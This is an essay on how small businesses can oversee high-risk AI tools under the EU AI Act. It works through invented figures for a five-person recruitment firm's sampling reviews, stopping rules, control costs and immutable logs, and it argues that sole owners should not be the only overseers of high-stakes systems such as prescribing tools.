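Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A conscientious recruiter could use such data to check whether her tool rejects disabled applicants unusually often. She must first consider whether less sensitive or synthetic data would do, and she must restrict access to the data and delete it on time. Few five-person firms have the skills for this, so most would need a specialist.

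Fines give the owner of a small firm only a modest reason to be careful. The EU AI Act caps a small firm's fine for breaching a deployer's duties at €15 million or 3% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. A recruitment firm with a turnover of €600,000 would therefore pay at most €18,000.

### A recruitment firm with five people

Suppose a firm has an owner and four recruiters. It receives 1,000 applications a month, and an AI tool rejects 800 of them. A recruiter would need about three minutes to read each rejected application, so the tool saves 40 hours a month. At €50 an hour, the owner saves €24,000 a year. All these figures are invented.

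When the tool works normally, 1% of its rejections are wrong. An update then makes it reject people with gaps in their careers, and the share rises to 5%, or 40 people a month. The firm's clients still get enough good candidates and keep paying, so the owner sees no drop in income. Even the maximum fine is less than the tool saves in a year. A discrimination claim could cost her much more, and as a sole trader she would also risk her own property, but someone would have to find the fault first.

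She could pay an outside recruitment specialist to read a random sample of the rejections. If 5% are wrong, each one has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 60 in a sample are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 0.05. So the reviewer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

This optimistically assumes that she recognises every error she reads. Participants in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues dealt with only about 40% of the hidden faults.

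| Share of rejections that are wrong | Share of errors the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding at least one in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 70% |
| 1% | All | 45% |

A reviewer who recognises 40% of errors would have to read about 150 rejections to again have a 95% chance of catching at least one. It may take less work to improve her judgement by giving her the job description and the client's criteria.

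How often the reviewer checks a sample also matters. If the fault appears just after a review and she reads 60 rejections every three months, the tool will have wrongly rejected about 125 people, on average, before she finds her first error. If she reads 20 a month, which is the same amount of work, the figure falls to about 62.

The last row of the table shows why one error shouldn't be enough to stop the tool. Even a tool that works normally produces some. The owner could adopt this rule instead:

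1. The reviewer reads 20 random rejections each month.
2. If she finds one that is wrong, she reads 60 more within a week.
3. If she finds another, the tool stops that day.
4. It restarts once she has read 60 decisions by the repaired version and found no more than one error.

With a perfect reviewer, this rule would stop the faulty tool after about seven weeks on average, by which time the tool would have wrongly rejected about 65 people. The rule would also needlessly stop a normal tool about once a year. A repaired tool that was wrong in 1% of its rejections would pass the restart test 88% of the time, and a tool that still had the fault would pass 19% of the time.

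Stopping the tool doesn't help the people it has already rejected. To help them, the firm would have to reread about 1,300 old rejections, which would take 65 hours and cost €3,250. This gives the owner another reason to hope that the reviewer is mistaken, so it is better for someone other than the owner to decide which rejections count as errors.

### What the controls cost and what they leave

The reviewer and the stopping rule are two of five controls that a firm this small could afford. They would cost the example firm about €5,900 a year altogether, or a quarter of what the tool saves.

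| Control | Yearly cost | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A stopping rule written in advance | €1,200, mostly for one needless pause | Rewrite the rule or reinterpret it |
| An outside reviewer on a fixed fee | €3,000 | Choose a lenient reviewer, or replace a strict one |
| A second person with power to pause the tool | €400 for training | Dismiss her or make her work unpleasant |
| Complaints that reach an outsider | €1,000 | Little, but most victims won't complain |
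| Logs the owner can't edit | €300 | Ignore them, or make decisions outside the system |

Stopping rules work because the owner writes them before she knows which result she will want to excuse. Her stake in the tool may lead her to set the limits too loosely, but anyone who reads them can at least see that. She should give the reviewer a copy and agree to a month's notice of any change, so that she can't alter a rule on the day it would stop the tool. Each rule also needs a number, because a rule such as "We will pause the tool if serious concerns arise" leaves her to decide what is serious.

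The outside reviewer should receive the same fee whatever she finds, and her contract should run for two years so that one bad report doesn't end it. The longer contract delays the pressure to please the owner before renewal but doesn't remove it. A trade association could do better by collecting fees from its members and assigning reviewers at random, as in the Gujarat experiment. Small firms already share outside data protection officers, so sharing an AI reviewer would be a familiar arrangement.

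The reviewer must also draw her own sample. The calculation above no longer applies if the owner picks the 60 decisions or explains away each doubtful one. In the One Thousand & One Voices case, the outside finance firm had access to the charges but relied on the founder to explain them.

A **second person with power to pause** the tool is the only one of these controls that can work within minutes. In this firm, that would be one of the recruiters, who sees the tool's output every day and can act when the owner is ill or asleep. But the owner she would be checking decides her pay and whether she keeps her job, a situation FINRA's rule is meant to prevent. In the stopping model, an employee with a small stake and an insecure job was the last to stop a faulty system. The firm can reduce her risk by letting her pause the tool without giving reasons and leaving the decision to restart it to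 the reviewer. A co-owner would be harder to punish but would share the profit.

Complaints should go to the reviewer as well as the firm. The AI Act requires deployers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and the same notice could include the reviewer's address. This costs little and can reveal faults that no sample would find, such as a form that doesn't work with a screen reader. Complaints are much less useful for finding ordinary wrong rejections, since applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. If complaints stop, the owner shouldn't conclude that the tool is working.

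All the other controls depend on logs. Without a complete list of rejections, the reviewer can't draw a fair sample and the firm can't find the people it should reconsider. The Act requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But the backdated records in the SEC's cases show that people can falsify records they hold, so a log held by the overseer proves little. The tool's developer or a storage company can hold a copy that nobody at the firm can change. The storage company is the better choice because the developer has its own reasons to hide a fault.

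If the owner can afford only some of these, she should start with the logs and the reviewer, and write the stopping rule with the reviewer's help. If the firm has a second person, involving them is almost free and worth doing. A complaints address matters more when the people affected can see what went wrong, as when a chatbot charges customers twice.

The owner might try to save money by having another AI model check the tool. For a few euros, a model could read all 800 rejections and pick out suspicious ones for the reviewer to check. But the owner would choose the model and its instructions, and two models can miss the same errors. The reviewer should still read some rejections chosen at random.

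A reviewer is harder for a one-person business to afford. Suppose a sole recruiter receives 100 applications a month and the tool saves her €2,400 a year. The number of decisions a reviewer must read depends mainly on how common errors are, and hardly at all on the size of the firm. So a reviewer would cost her about as much as one costs the larger firm, which is more than the tool saves her.

Sole recruiters who use the same tool could share one reviewer, who would read a few rejections from each of them. The reviewer would detect faults in the tool itself but could miss a bad setting in one person's account. A recruiter who can't find anyone to share with should use the tool only to sort applications into a reading order, and should look at each one herself before rejecting it, because rejections are the decisions that need checking. She would lose much of the time the tool saves.

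### When an owner should not be the overseer

Even with these controls, the recruitment firm's tool would wrongly reject about 65 people before it stopped. That is a real harm, but most of them could apply elsewhere, and the firm could go back to some of them. The same arrangement would be unacceptable if each error could cripple someone.

For example, the sole owner of an online clinic might earn a fee for every prescription. If her AI tool approves 1,000 a month and a fault makes 5% of them unsafe, about 80 patients would receive an unsafe prescription before the same stopping rule halted the tool. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards can't make this safe, so a clinician has to approve each one before the patient receives it. The clinician should earn the same whether she approves or refuses.

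An owner should not be the only overseer of an AI system when one error could do serious, irreversible harm before an outsider could check the system's work. This applies to AI used for prescribing or diagnosis, agents that can move clients' money, and systems that control dangerous machinery. It also applies to decisions about people who can't easily complain, such as young children or patients with dementia, because a complaints channel would not protect them.

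Requiring a clinician or a second signatory favours large firms, which can spread the cost over more customers, and in a remote area the alternative to a one-person clinic may be no clinic. But small firms can share a clinician as they share an accountant, and the cost is part of providing the service safely. Financial regulators already vary their requirements with the service provided. The FCA's guidance on lending platforms depends on what the firm sells, and the SEC demands more independence where a compliance officer protects a fund's investors.

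For lower-risk uses, such as screening applications or drafting replies to customers, an owner can reasonably oversee her own tool if someone outside the firm can see the records and she has agreed in advance when to stop using it. A regulator could set out both conditions on a one-page form and ask small deployers to keep a copy that lists the outsider's name and the date of the last review.
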